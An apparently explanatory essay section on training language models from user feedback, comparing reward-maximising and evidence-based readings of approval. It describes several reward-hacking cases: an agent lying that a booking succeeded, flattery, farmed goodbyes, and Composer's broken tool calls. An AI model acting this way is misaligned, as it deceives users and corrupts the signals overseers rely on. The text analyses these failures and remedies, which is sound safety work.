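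The most recent evidence suggests that earlier studies may have underestimated how useful complaints are. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), two models revised answers that real users had complained about. Seeing the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. But when only the revision informed by the complaint had fixed the problem, a language-model judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. Studies that rely on such judges could therefore miss real improvements.

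One weakness of these figures is that a language model also judged whether each problem had been fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human checkers on the real conversations. Agreement was much better in a second test, in which a language model damaged good answers and wrote the complaints about them. In that test, complaints raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller model's from 43% to 78%. Neither test involved retraining a model, so the results show that complaints contain useful information but not how much of it a model would retain after training on them.

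### Would it help to read approval as evidence?

Cursor, OpenAI, Meta, and Williams and colleagues all trained their models to obtain more approval, which is the reward view of feedback. An action-signalling learner would instead treat approval as evidence about which action is right, and would avoid some of these failures but not others.

Suppose people who are told that a booking succeeded press "good" 90% of the time, whether or not it did. A reward-maximising agent then has an incentive to lie when a booking fails. An action-signalling learner, which treats feedback as evidence about which action was correct, could avoid this if it takes account of what people can see. The press is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it is no evidence that lying was right. But the designer has to build in that knowledge. The Advise algorithm, with its trainer consistency fixed at 0.8,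 would multiply the odds that lying is correct by 4 after every "good" press.

The repeated goodbyes have a similar remedy. A learner that records whether the user was already leaving can learn that people give hearts at the end of a conversation and don't approve of a goodbye in the middle.

Flattery is harder to avoid, because the user sees the whole answer and sincerely prefers it. A learner that correctly infers what the user thinks is right will still flatter. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* uses complaints as evidence of what the answer should have been, yet it shows that, under idealised assumptions, its method amounts to maximising the user's hidden reward. Adding more users doesn't help if they share the same bias. Even with a consistency of only 0.55, twenty more thumbs-up than thumbs-down for flattery would raise the learner's estimated odds that flattery is right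 to about 55 to 1.

Treating feedback as a measure of advantage, as COACH does, gives no better protection against flattery. Users may stop praising flattery once it becomes routine, but COACH does not change the policy when feedback stops, so the agent would keep flattering them.

An agent could also learn to make broken tool calls, as Composer did, without treating feedback as reward. Suppose honest attempts at a hard task have received two more criticisms than praises, while the software has discarded every broken call. At a consistency of 0.8, Advise would calculate a probability of 0.06 that an honest attempt is right and leave the broken call at 0.5, so it would choose the broken call too. The missing data causes the problem, and Cursor solved it by counting the broken calls.

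In these cases the designer needs a measure of success that does not depend on approval, such as whether an edit stays in place or a booking exists. The robot in the aisle, for example, can record whether it and the person passed each other. If the tune brings more "good" presses but no more successful passes, the robot can stop counting the extra presses as success. A chatbot that encourages someone's gambling has no such record, because the losses may come months after the thumbs-up.
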